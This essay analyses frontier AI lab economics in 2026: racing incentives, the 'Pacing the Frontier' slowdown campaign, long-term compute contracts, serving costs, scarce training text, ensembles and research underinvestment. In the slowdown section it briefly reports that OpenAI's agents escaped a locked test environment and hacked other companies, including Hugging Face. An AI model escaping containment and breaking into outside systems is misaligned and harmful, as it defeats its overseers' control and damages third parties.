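In a prisoner's dilemma, each lab does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both labs race and score 1 each, though they would score 3 each if both slowed down. Proof that the rival has slowed down doesn't help, because a lab that races would then score 4 instead of 3. The labs would need a penalty for cheating, such as a law with large fines.

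In an assurance game, a lab races only because it fears being left behind, and would rather slow down if it knew its rival would too. With these payoffs, it should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Inspections might then be enough to reassure it. But trust gets harder with every extra competitor. If a lab has five rivals and gives each an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that all five will is only 59 per cent.

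The labs' statements fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. Lawfare quotes a market-leading company saying it expects to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably do the same. But a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to say this, since it gains if others believe it and slow down. In either game, no lab wants to slow down first, so each has to keep using its efficiency gains to build better models.

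### The debate over pacing the frontier

Support for slowing down grew after an accident. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of AI labs published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among those who signed. The signatories wrote that intense competitive pressure kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

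In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside each lab, with access like an employee's, to check whether it keeps its commitments. Labs in democratic countries would next agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Those governments would then seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the evaluators immediately, without waiting for its rivals. Amodei said that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, not halting training. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

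The labs have agreed in public, but a joint slowdown still faces obstacles. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) names competition, profit and opposition from President Trump. Competition law is another, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) had warned that fear of antitrust action could discourage labs from cooperating even when it was clearly beneficial. Nine days after the labs' endorsements, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating to slow AI down, possibly harming paying subscribers.

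An agreement would also have to limit more than training compute. If labs capped only that, better methods would still triple their effective compute every year at the lower estimate, and labs would have a strong reason to fund efficiency research. Amodei's proposal avoids this problem because it concerns how fast capabilities improve, whatever the cause, but capability is harder to define and measure than compute. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman has taken employees through three proposals the industry has discussed, and says that getting all the frontier developers to agree on one is unlikely to be easy.

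Some observers suspect commercial motives. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best way to sell AI. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, had already listed some cynical explanations in August. The labs might want to cut spending before going public, or they might have run out of chips. Siegler also noted that the chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon seemed content to let others lead and to offer customers whichever model was good enough at a reasonable price.

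A joint slowdown could suit the leading labs, because if every lab trained smaller models, each could keep its place in the market for less money. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) accepts that calls for a slowdown may be sincere but thinks the labs could also use the time to deal with problems that rapid progress has created. Allyn (2026) reports in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that critics fear smaller firms would lose their chance to catch up. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for restraint while his company was winning.

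But the labs also had something to lose. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay, and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's stock-market listing. A company that wanted only to please investors would probably have chosen another time to warn that its product was improving too fast. The commercial and safety explanations are compatible, and both depend on the fact that a lab loses much less by slowing down when its rivals do too.

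Calls to slow down have so far had little visible effect on the size of training runs. Siegler reported in August that OpenAI was pausing development of some of its most capable models, but in September the company released Astra, the product of its largest run yet. In November, Amodei (2026) conceded in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also speeds up the field. He asked for a law that includes limits on how fast AI can improve itself. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's attempt to lead on both capability and safety pushes its rivals to race on capability as well.

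### Contracts that run until 2045

Labs also sign contracts for computing years before they need it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that Anthropic's commitments total $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to a filing of 10 November. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

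Anthropic can't simply cancel its cloud contracts if a better method reduces the computing capacity it needs. It owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, as Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. It pays as the companies deliver the capacity, rather than all at once.

Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, many of which can leave with little or no notice. As of June, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its obligations. *Anthropic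 swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts its third-quarter revenue at just under $17 billion. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion due in the coming year.

These contracts change what a lab does with an efficiency gain. In the saturated market described earlier, the lab turned down an improvement worth $200 million because the extra computing cost $250 million. If the lab has already committed to pay for that computing, and could earn only $100 million by using it to serve customers or transferring it to another company, the larger run becomes the better choice. A method that halves the compute needed for a model doesn't halve the lab's bill, so the lab may as well train a bigger model.

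That applies only when a lab has more computing than it needs. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had too little and relied on the expensive short-term contracts described in section two. Any computing it saved then could have replaced some of those purchases and cut its costs immediately. The long-term contracts will push it towards larger runs if customer demand falls short of the capacity it has ordered, most of which has yet to arrive.

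## When serving costs and scarce data make efficiency pay

A lab pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. In 2024, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on inference as on its final training runs. If many people will use a model, making it smaller can be worthwhile even if that makes training more expensive. Labs also have a growing reason to economise on training text, which is running short.

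### When serving overtakes training

Over its lifetime, a model needs computation for its training and for every token that it reads or writes for users:

lifetime compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens + 2 × parameters × tokens served

If a model uses all its parameters on every token, serving it takes more total compute than training it did once it has handled three times as many tokens as it trained on. The 100-billion-parameter model from the first section trained on 2 trillion tokens, so it reaches that point at 6 trillion. With 10 million users each using 10,000 tokens a day, it would get there in 60 days.

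The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores what happens afterwards. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, fixed the loss instead and looked for the model that reaches it with the least lifetime compute. A smaller model can match a larger one if it trains on more text. The table applies their method to the 100-billion-parameter model, using the corrected Chinchilla formula from section three. All three models have the same predicted loss, and the last four columns are in units of 10^24 FLOP:

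| Parameters | Training tokens | Training | Total after serving 2 trillion tokens | After 20 trillion | After 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 21.2 |
| 50 billion | 5.2 trillion | 1.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 11.6 |
| 25 billion | 43.5 trillion | 6.5 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 11.5 |

The 50-billion-parameter model takes about 30 per cent more compute to train than the larger one, but it makes up the difference after serving 3.7 trillion tokens. A model half that size needs so much training text that it has to serve about 99 trillion tokens before its total compute matches that of the 50-billion-parameter model.

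In an example from Sardana and colleagues, a developer plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and serve 2 trillion tokens with it. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more text instead would cut lifetime compute by 17 per cent. For a model that matches the quality of a 30-billion-parameter one and serves 10 trillion tokens, the saving is 28 per cent. But the lab has to guess before training how popular the model will be, and if few people use it, the extra training is wasted.

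The method also assumes that the loss keeps falling when a small model is trained on far more text than usual. To test this, the team trained 47 models on between 10 and 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss was still falling at the highest ratio, which they tried only on their smallest model. However, formulas fitted to ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra text would help, so the two smaller models in the table, especially the smallest, would probably need more text than the table shows.

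Meta's Llama 3 models, trained on about 15 trillion tokens and released in 2024, are a well-known example of training past the Chinchilla ratio. The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Tramel's list of models and their training data gives 38.5 tokens per parameter for the 405-billion-parameter version and 250 for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. These ratios differ partly because a developer that has prepared a large collection of text can use it for every size of model. But *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) also attributes the general move away from the Chinchilla ratio to the cost of inference.

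Reasoning models strengthen the case for small size because they may write thousands of tokens before they answer.

### Using part of the model for each token

A mixture-of-experts design reduces both terms of the lifetime formula, because only the active parameters count. In each layer that has experts, a small component called the router gives every expert a score for the current token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, compared its Trinity Large with several others:

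| Model | Experts chosen per token | Share of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.8% |
| Trinity Large | 4 of 256 | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 8 of 160 | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 | 6.3% |

The share of parameters in use is higher than the share of experts in use, because some parts of the network process every token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 5.5 per cent of its 671 billion parameters for each token.

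These models save computation but not memory. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, announced in June 2026, has 1 trillion parameters, of which 35 billion are active (Willison, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the model fills a terabyte of memory, or at least 13 H100 chips, though it does only as much arithmetic per token as a 35-billion-parameter model. A company with many users can keep all those chips busy. Someone running a model on a single machine may be better off with a smaller one that uses all its parameters.

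Using very few experts also makes training harder. Arcee AI had to increase the number of layers without experts from three to six to keep the routing stable.

### Small copies of a lab's own models

A lab can also train a large model and then distil it into a small one that is cheaper to serve. The cost of training the large model is less of an objection here than in the first section, because the lab wanted that model anyway and has already paid for it.

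OpenAI's "mini" models are probably an example. Epoch AI thinks, based on their speed, that they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no preference. If the smaller model had a fifth of the active parameters, it would need 80 per cent less computation for the same number of tokens.

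The vote probably overstates how good GPT-5-mini is, since many everyday questions are too easy to show the difference between models. Mini models often do worse on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. Epoch AI would also be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities. A lab that wants a better small model will therefore eventually need a better large model as its teacher.

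### Cheapness as a selling point

In one week of July 2026, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta released new models and promoted them partly on cost, according to TechNews' *AI 競賽進入「省錢」時代，各家新模型拚成本效率* (2026). OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 could get more work done with far fewer tokens. By the lifetime formula, halving the tokens a model needs for a task saves as much on serving as halving its active parameters.

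Microsoft promised "high performance and lower cost" from MAI-Code-1-Flash, a programming model it announced alongside MAI-Thinking-1. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 137 billion parameters, of which only 5 billion are active. In August, NVIDIA (2026) released a model with 30 billion parameters and 3 billion active, which it recommends for long-running agents. Such agents can use enormous numbers of tokens, so their owners care a great deal about the price per token.

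Arcee AI charged 28 times less for Trinity-Large-Thinking than Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.6. Neurohive's *Trinity-Large-Thinking 400B* describes the two models as equals on agent benchmarks. Anthropic may charge a higher margin, so the price difference doesn't show that Trinity needs 28 times less computation.

A low price soon becomes ordinary, because the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. At the slowest of those rates, a model that is 28 times cheaper than its rivals is about 18 months ahead of them on price. Labs were also still scaling despite the emphasis on cost. OpenAI followed the cost-efficient GPT-5.6 with Astra, its largest training run, two months later.

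### How much text is left

Training a small model for longer saves computation on serving but needs more text. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate that the public internet holds the equivalent of about 300 trillion usable tokens written by people. They multiplied the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index by about 7,000 bytes of text per page and divided by 4 bytes per token, which gives some 440 trillion tokens, or 510 trillion after allowing for the uncertainty in each figure. They then assumed that only 10 to 40 per cent of this text was good enough to train on, and that repeating it would be equivalent to having three to five times as much. The result could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

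Villalobos and colleagues expected labs to be using the entire estimated stock of text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the central estimate. Developments since then fit that forecast fairly well. DeepSeek-V4 was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about a ninth of the stock. If the largest training sets grow 2.4-fold a year from that size, as the forecast assumed, they will reach the full stock in two and a half years. At the 3.7-fold rate in Epoch AI's data, they will reach it in about 20 months.

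The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. Some developers have already trained on more than that. Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 417* that by mid-2025 Alibaba was using up to 35 trillion tokens for its Qwen models. The two estimates probably differ mainly in how good a page must be to count, and the larger one also allows for repetition. Each additional token will therefore be of lower quality or cost more, but labs are unlikely to run out of text on a particular date.

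The data shortage is worse outside English. Chinese makes up only 1.3 per cent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets for AI by 2028.

Synthetic data can fill some of the gap. More than 8 trillion of Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens were synthetic, mostly rewritten web pages. Labs can also buy text and tasks from experts. In *A Stargate for Data*, Will DePue of OpenAI puts the industry's spending on outside data at about $7 billion a year and expects more than $100 billion by 2030. DePue thinks data already limits AI more than computation does, and that labs are also running short of hard tasks for reinforcement learning.

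Labs still spend far more on computation than on data. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 alone was higher than the $7 billion the whole industry spends on outside data in a year, though that figure leaves out the labs' own data teams. But the best data for a particular job may be impossible to buy at any price.

### Reading the same text again

The easiest way to get more out of a limited collection of text is to train on it more than once. Each pass is called an epoch. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models to find out how much the later passes help. In one comparison, they trained a model with 8.7 billion parameters on 44 billion tokens for four epochs, and an identical model on 178 billion unique tokens for one. The first model's loss was only 0.5 per cent higher. According to the corrected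 Chinchilla formula, about a fifth more compute would make up that difference.

Later passes add less and less. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted this formula:

equivalent fresh tokens = U + 15 × U × (1 − e^(−r/15))

U is the number of different tokens, and r is the number of passes after the first. A trillion tokens read 4 times are worth about 3.7 trillion fresh ones, and read 16 times they are worth 10.5 trillion. They can never be worth more than 16 trillion, however many times they are read.

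A model that reads the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else, which is known as overfitting. The formula leaves this out, so in it another pass never does harm. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared repeated runs with models that had read the same text only once, and about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss.

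They also found that a second pass is worth 87 to 102 per cent as much as fresh text. How quickly the value falls after that depends on the ratio of training tokens to parameters. Repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones after about five passes near the Chinchilla ratio, and after about ten at 300 tokens per parameter. A lab that keeps a model small to save on serving costs can therefore also get more out of repeating its data.

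Large models gain less from repeating their training data. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A lab with a fixed collection of text can put extra compute into a larger model and more passes for a while, but eventually the loss starts to rise. These models are tiny by frontier standards, so the exact numbers may not apply to frontier models.

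### Learning more from a fixed amount of text

Overfitting comes partly from the training recipe. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how a lab should train with unlimited compute but no more text. They note that the supply of web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while pre-training compute grows fourfold.

To imitate this situation, they gave every model the same 200 million tokens and looked for the lowest loss they could reach, however much compute it took. They began with the usual approach of adding parameters and passes over the data, but this soon stopped working, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

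They first increased weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and makes it harder to memorise the training text. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With weight decay tuned for each size, larger models again did better than smaller ones, and the loss followed a smooth curve that they could extend to a model of unlimited size.

The second improvement was to train an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged. The team trained each model on the same text, but with a different random starting point and with the text in a different order. One theory is that each model learns different useful patterns, so the ensemble captures more of them than any single model. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than the team predicted for a single model of unlimited size.

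Kim and colleagues measured the benefit by how much more text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss:

| Recipe | Lowest loss | Text saved, at the predicted limit | Text saved, best models actually trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Tuned weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The last two losses are predictions for unlimited compute. The 3.75-fold figure comes from an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each model was trained on the text 16 times, as the team's rule for ensembles suggests, training all five took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP. Training a Chinchilla-sized model once on the same text would take 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP, about 11,000 times less.

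An ensemble is also expensive to serve, because every member has to process every token. To reduce that cost, the team had eight 300-million-parameter models generate text together, then trained one model the size of a single member on a mixture of that text and the original. This model kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's advantage at an eighth of the serving cost.

The methods also worked on an existing model. The team gave a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further training in mathematics, using 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens in a collection. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained in the ordinary way on all 73 billion.

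The main experiments used 200 million tokens, and DeepSeek-V4's training set was 165,000 times larger. The team found similar savings when it repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens. It predicts from fitted curves that the savings will persist with more text, but nobody has published a test near the scale of a frontier model.

Later work has made the approach more predictable. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million tokens. With an earlier recipe, the loss fell to a minimum of 3.35 at about 10^19 FLOP, and more compute made the model worse. Baron and colleagues used small runs to work out how weight decay and the learning rate should change with scale, and when to add models to the ensemble. Their recipe reached a loss of 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and below 3.20 at 10^20.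 A lab that has run out of text could use rules like these to plan a larger run, much as it uses ordinary scaling laws now.

Other methods save less text but are simpler. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on each passage both in full and with some of the words hidden. They estimate that this is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text, though it requires more computation at every step. *q0* (2026) responds to the objection that labs can't afford to pre-train several large models independently by building an ensemble from copies saved at different points in a single run.

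### What a lab would pay to save text

Whether a frontier lab should use ensembles depends on the price of text. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained used text about 1.8 times as efficiently as their best single model (3.75 ÷ 2.09). It took roughly ten times the compute, because it consisted of five models and each made about twice as many passes over the text. If the same ratios held at full scale, a lab with a $100 million training run would have to spend another $900 million to get the benefit of 80 per cent more text. At present it could probably buy or generate that text for less.

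The comparison will change if compute keeps getting cheaper and new text keeps getting harder to find. It is already different where little text exists, as with a rare language or a company's private records. A small training run there may cost only a few thousand dollars, so a lab can afford ten times the compute, and it may have no other way to get more out of the data.

When a lab expects a model to be popular, it trains a smaller one on more text to save computation on serving. When text is scarce, it instead spends more computation on training a larger model or several models. A lab short of both text and serving capacity can train an ensemble and distil it into one small model, which needs less text to train and takes less computation to serve. But the lab must first pay for the extra training computation, so even efficiency gives it a reason to buy more chips.

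## The case that labs invest too little in new ideas

OpenAI used about nine tenths of its 2024 research compute for work other than final training runs, so the largest labs do conduct research. Their critics argue that the labs spend most of their research money refining an approach they all share, and too little looking for a different one.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI), whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he made the best-known version of the complaint that labs invest too little in new ideas.

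Sutskever says that from 2012 to 2020, researchers tried many approaches to see what worked. In his account, GPT-3 and the scaling laws then convinced everyone that pre-training would improve reliably with more compute and data, and companies spent the next five years scaling it up. They liked the low risk, described in section three, and all ended up doing the same thing, so there were eventually more companies than ideas.

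Sutskever thinks that period is over. Text for pre-training is finite, and models are already so large that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform AI. In his view, models lack the ability to generalise, or to handle situations unlike those they have practised. He compares a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Sutskever concludes that people have a better way of learning. He has ideas about how it works but wouldn't discuss them in public.

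A hundredfold increase is slightly larger than the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In section three's worked example, it removes about 56 per cent of the loss above the unavoidable minimum. As with the scaling paradox Ord described for Forethought, we can't tell from that figure alone how much more useful the model would be.

Sutskever also argues that researchers don't need the largest computers to show that an idea works. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, ran on two GPUs. No experiment in the original Transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimates are equivalent to about two of today's. In the 1990s, people had good ideas, but their computers were too small to test them convincingly. He says computers are now big enough and good ideas are scarcer. He accepts that building the very best system takes much more compute, especially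 while every company follows the same approach.

### Can a small company find the next Transformer?

Patel objected that the Transformer didn't become the standard design as soon as its inventors showed it. Other researchers built on it because it kept working with more and more compute. Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, without a frontier lab's chips, would know which of 50 ideas was the next Transformer.

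At the prices in section four, a trial with a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute costs about $11 million, so SSI could test all 50 ideas at that size for about $550 million. Testing them all at a tenth of Grok 4's compute would cost about $5.5 billion, and SSI had raised only $3 billion at the time. But if it used the smaller trials to pick the best five ideas and tested only those at the larger size, the whole search would cost about $1.1 billion.

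That works only if the cheaper trials pick the right five, and an improvement that depends on scale may look useless in a small test. The Transformer would have passed such a test easily, because it had about a 23-fold advantage over its best rival with less than a hundred-millionth of Grok 4's training compute. A twofold improvement would be much easier to miss.

Patel also pointed out that companies like OpenAI reportedly spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI had raised in total. Sutskever replied that the gap in research budgets is smaller than it looks from the headline figures. Much of what his rivals raise goes to inference, he said. A company with a product also needs engineers and salespeople, and its researchers have to work on product features. The rest is divided among many projects and kinds of data.

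OpenAI's figures from section two support part of this. It spent about $17 billion on computing in 2025, of which about $8 billion went to research. If SSI had spread its $3 billion evenly over three years and spent it all on computing, OpenAI's total computing budget would have been 17 times SSI's, but its research compute only eight times. If OpenAI split its research compute evenly among, say, ten projects, each would get $800 million, less than the $1 billion a year that SSI could put into one idea, though SSI also has salaries to pay. But if one of those projects looked like the next Transformer, OpenAI could triple its budget to $2.4 billion, more than twice what SSI could spend.

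SSI may be more patient, though. Sutskever said that a correct idea can fail because of a bug in the experiment, and that a researcher needs a strong belief in the idea to know to keep debugging. That belief may be harder to defend at a lab with a large training run to prepare.

Large labs have nevertheless produced many of the main ideas. NVIDIA (2026) credits Sutskever with contributions to AlexNet, the Go program AlphaGo, sequence-to-sequence learning (an early method for machine translation) and the GPT models, and with leading the research behind reasoning models such as o1. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, and the rest came from Google or OpenAI. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, in the middle of what Sutskever calls the age of scaling, so a lab can scale up and still find something new. Sutskever might reply that these projects needed good researchers with the freedom to explore,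 and that researchers have less of that freedom now that the labs have products to sell. The labs' published budgets aren't detailed enough to show whether that is true.

### Hooker's case against scale

Sara Hooker doubts that scale works as well as the labs assume. She used to head Cohere Labs and was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism*. She later co-founded Adaption Labs, according to *Bigger models will no longer be performant*, so she may have a commercial interest in the question.

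In 2024, Hooker asked in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* whether bigger is always better. She argues in her later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. Her best-known evidence is that Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and that Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of the parameters. Dubach (2026) repeats both comparisons in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*. Hooker also plotted two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found that such wins by smaller models were part of a systematic trend.

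However, these comparisons use parameter counts, and a small model can take a lot of compute to train. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. That is more than twice the training compute of GPT-3, which is about the size of BLOOM.

The older models were also trained with older data and methods. Among models trained the same way, larger ones still perform better, as with the distilled copies of R1 in section seven. Hooker's trend is good evidence that better data and methods improve models a lot, but a lab can use them in a large model too, as Meta did when it trained a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters.

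She has a stronger argument when she says that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not how well a model will do its job. Section three describes some successful forecasts of test scores, but only under favourable conditions. This weakens the claim that scaling is a safe investment, though it doesn't make research any safer.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker used the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

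Neural networks lost this lottery for decades. By the end of the 1980s, researchers had most of the techniques they needed, including backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each parameter. But CPUs, the ordinary processors, were built for complicated instructions and had to fetch data from memory through a single narrow channel. That made them slow at multiplying large tables of numbers, which is most of what a neural network does. The programming languages popular in AI, LISP and Prolog, suited systems based on logical rules.

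Researchers found that GPUs, designed for video games and film graphics, could do a neural network's multiplications in parallel. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same problem with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Chip designers now build specifically for neural networks, and Hooker worries that this makes other ideas more expensive to try. By her 2020 figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and makes economic sense only if it is used for more than three years, so designers build for methods that already have customers. Capsule networks, an alternative design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about text diffusion models, which refine a whole passage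 in several steps instead of writing it one token at a time.

Suppose a new method needs half the FLOP of the standard one but runs at 10 per cent of a chip's peak speed instead of 40 per cent. It takes twice as many chip-hours and so costs twice as much. A lab would reject it, even though it would be cheaper on a chip that suited it. A lab with contracts for many billions of dollars' worth of today's chips has even less reason to wait for such a chip.

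But good chip support can't fully explain why Transformers beat LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by how much computation they needed rather than how long it took on a chip, and the Transformer still needed far less. The hardware lottery may still have helped Transformers indirectly, through years of tuning that LSTMs didn't get. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

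Researchers can also shape which chips get built next. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for hardware that isn't widely available yet, which gives manufacturers a market to build for. Frontier labs are in the best position to influence chip design because they place the largest orders. They can use that influence to support unusual ideas or to make Transformers faster.

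### When rivals share the benefits

Economists have a more general reason to expect companies to do too little research. A company pays the full cost of its research but gets only part of the benefit, because others learn from the result, an effect called a spillover. Sutskever told Patel that in AI so far, when one company produces an advance, the others scramble to build something similar, and competition then pushes prices down.

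Suppose an idea costs $100 million to pursue and has a 20 per cent chance of success. Success would be worth $1 billion to the world as a whole, including customers and rival labs, so on average the project brings $200 million, twice its cost. But the lab itself earns an extra $40 million a month from success, and only until its rivals catch up:

| Months until rivals catch up | Lab's earnings if the idea works | Average earnings, allowing for failure | Worth $100 million to the lab? |
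|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $120 million | $24 million | No |
| 6 | $240 million | $48 million | No |
| 12 | $480 million | $96 million | No |
| 18 | $720 million | $144 million | Yes |

The lab breaks even only if it keeps its lead for twelve and a half months. After o1, rivals needed only months to build their own reasoning models. A lab that spends the $100 million on chips doesn't have this problem. Because rivals also benefit from a lab's research, the lab can have reason to choose scale even when research would do more good overall.

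The effect is probably strongest for simple, general ideas like the Transformer, which any lab can use once it knows about them, and weaker for tricks that work only with one lab's own software, which are harder to copy. That would explain how labs could spend billions on experiments and still neglect the kind of idea Sutskever wants.

Several things weaken the argument, however. Labs can keep their methods secret, as Sutskever does, which lengthens their lead but also stops others from building on the discovery. Large labs also keep more of the benefit, since they can immediately apply a better method to an enormous amount of compute. And some of the winner's $40 million a month comes from customers who leave its rivals. That money is a gain for the lab but not for the industry as a whole, so competition can also lead labs to spend too much on research. If five labs secretly pursue the same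 idea, the industry pays for the same research five times. We can't tell from theory alone whether labs spend too little or too much.

The argument also assumes that faster progress is good for everyone else. Many of the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would probably dispute that. If a new method also makes AI more dangerous, part of the spillover is harmful, and a lab that ignores that harm may do too much of this research.

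### The progress of 2026

Labs made great progress in 2026 without any public sign of the new learning method that Sutskever is looking for. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by more than 10 points between December 2025 and September 2026. In November, Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

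Sutskever had said that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". That clearly hasn't happened yet, but he expected models to keep improving for a while and put a system that learns as well as a person 5 to 20 years away, so one good year doesn't refute him. Mathematics also suits the current approach unusually well, because a computer can check a proof, which gives the training program an exact measure of whether the model succeeded. Sutskever's complaint is that models need far too much practice, and we can't tell from a proof how much practice the model needed to produce it.

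His remark about a hundredfold increase looks weaker. If training compute followed its usual trend of 4.4-fold growth a year, it grew about fivefold in the 13 months after the interview. Better methods and data added to that, by an amount that depends on which estimate from section four is right:

| Yearly gain from methods and data | Gain over 13 months | Growth in effective compute | Share due to scale, in doublings |
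|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3× | 16× | 57% |
| 10× | 12× | 60× | 39% |

In both cases effective compute grew less than a hundredfold, yet AI went from scoring impressively on tests to solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years. Many people would call that a transformation. The compute figures are based on trends, though, and nobody outside the labs knows how much compute went into the best models of 2026.

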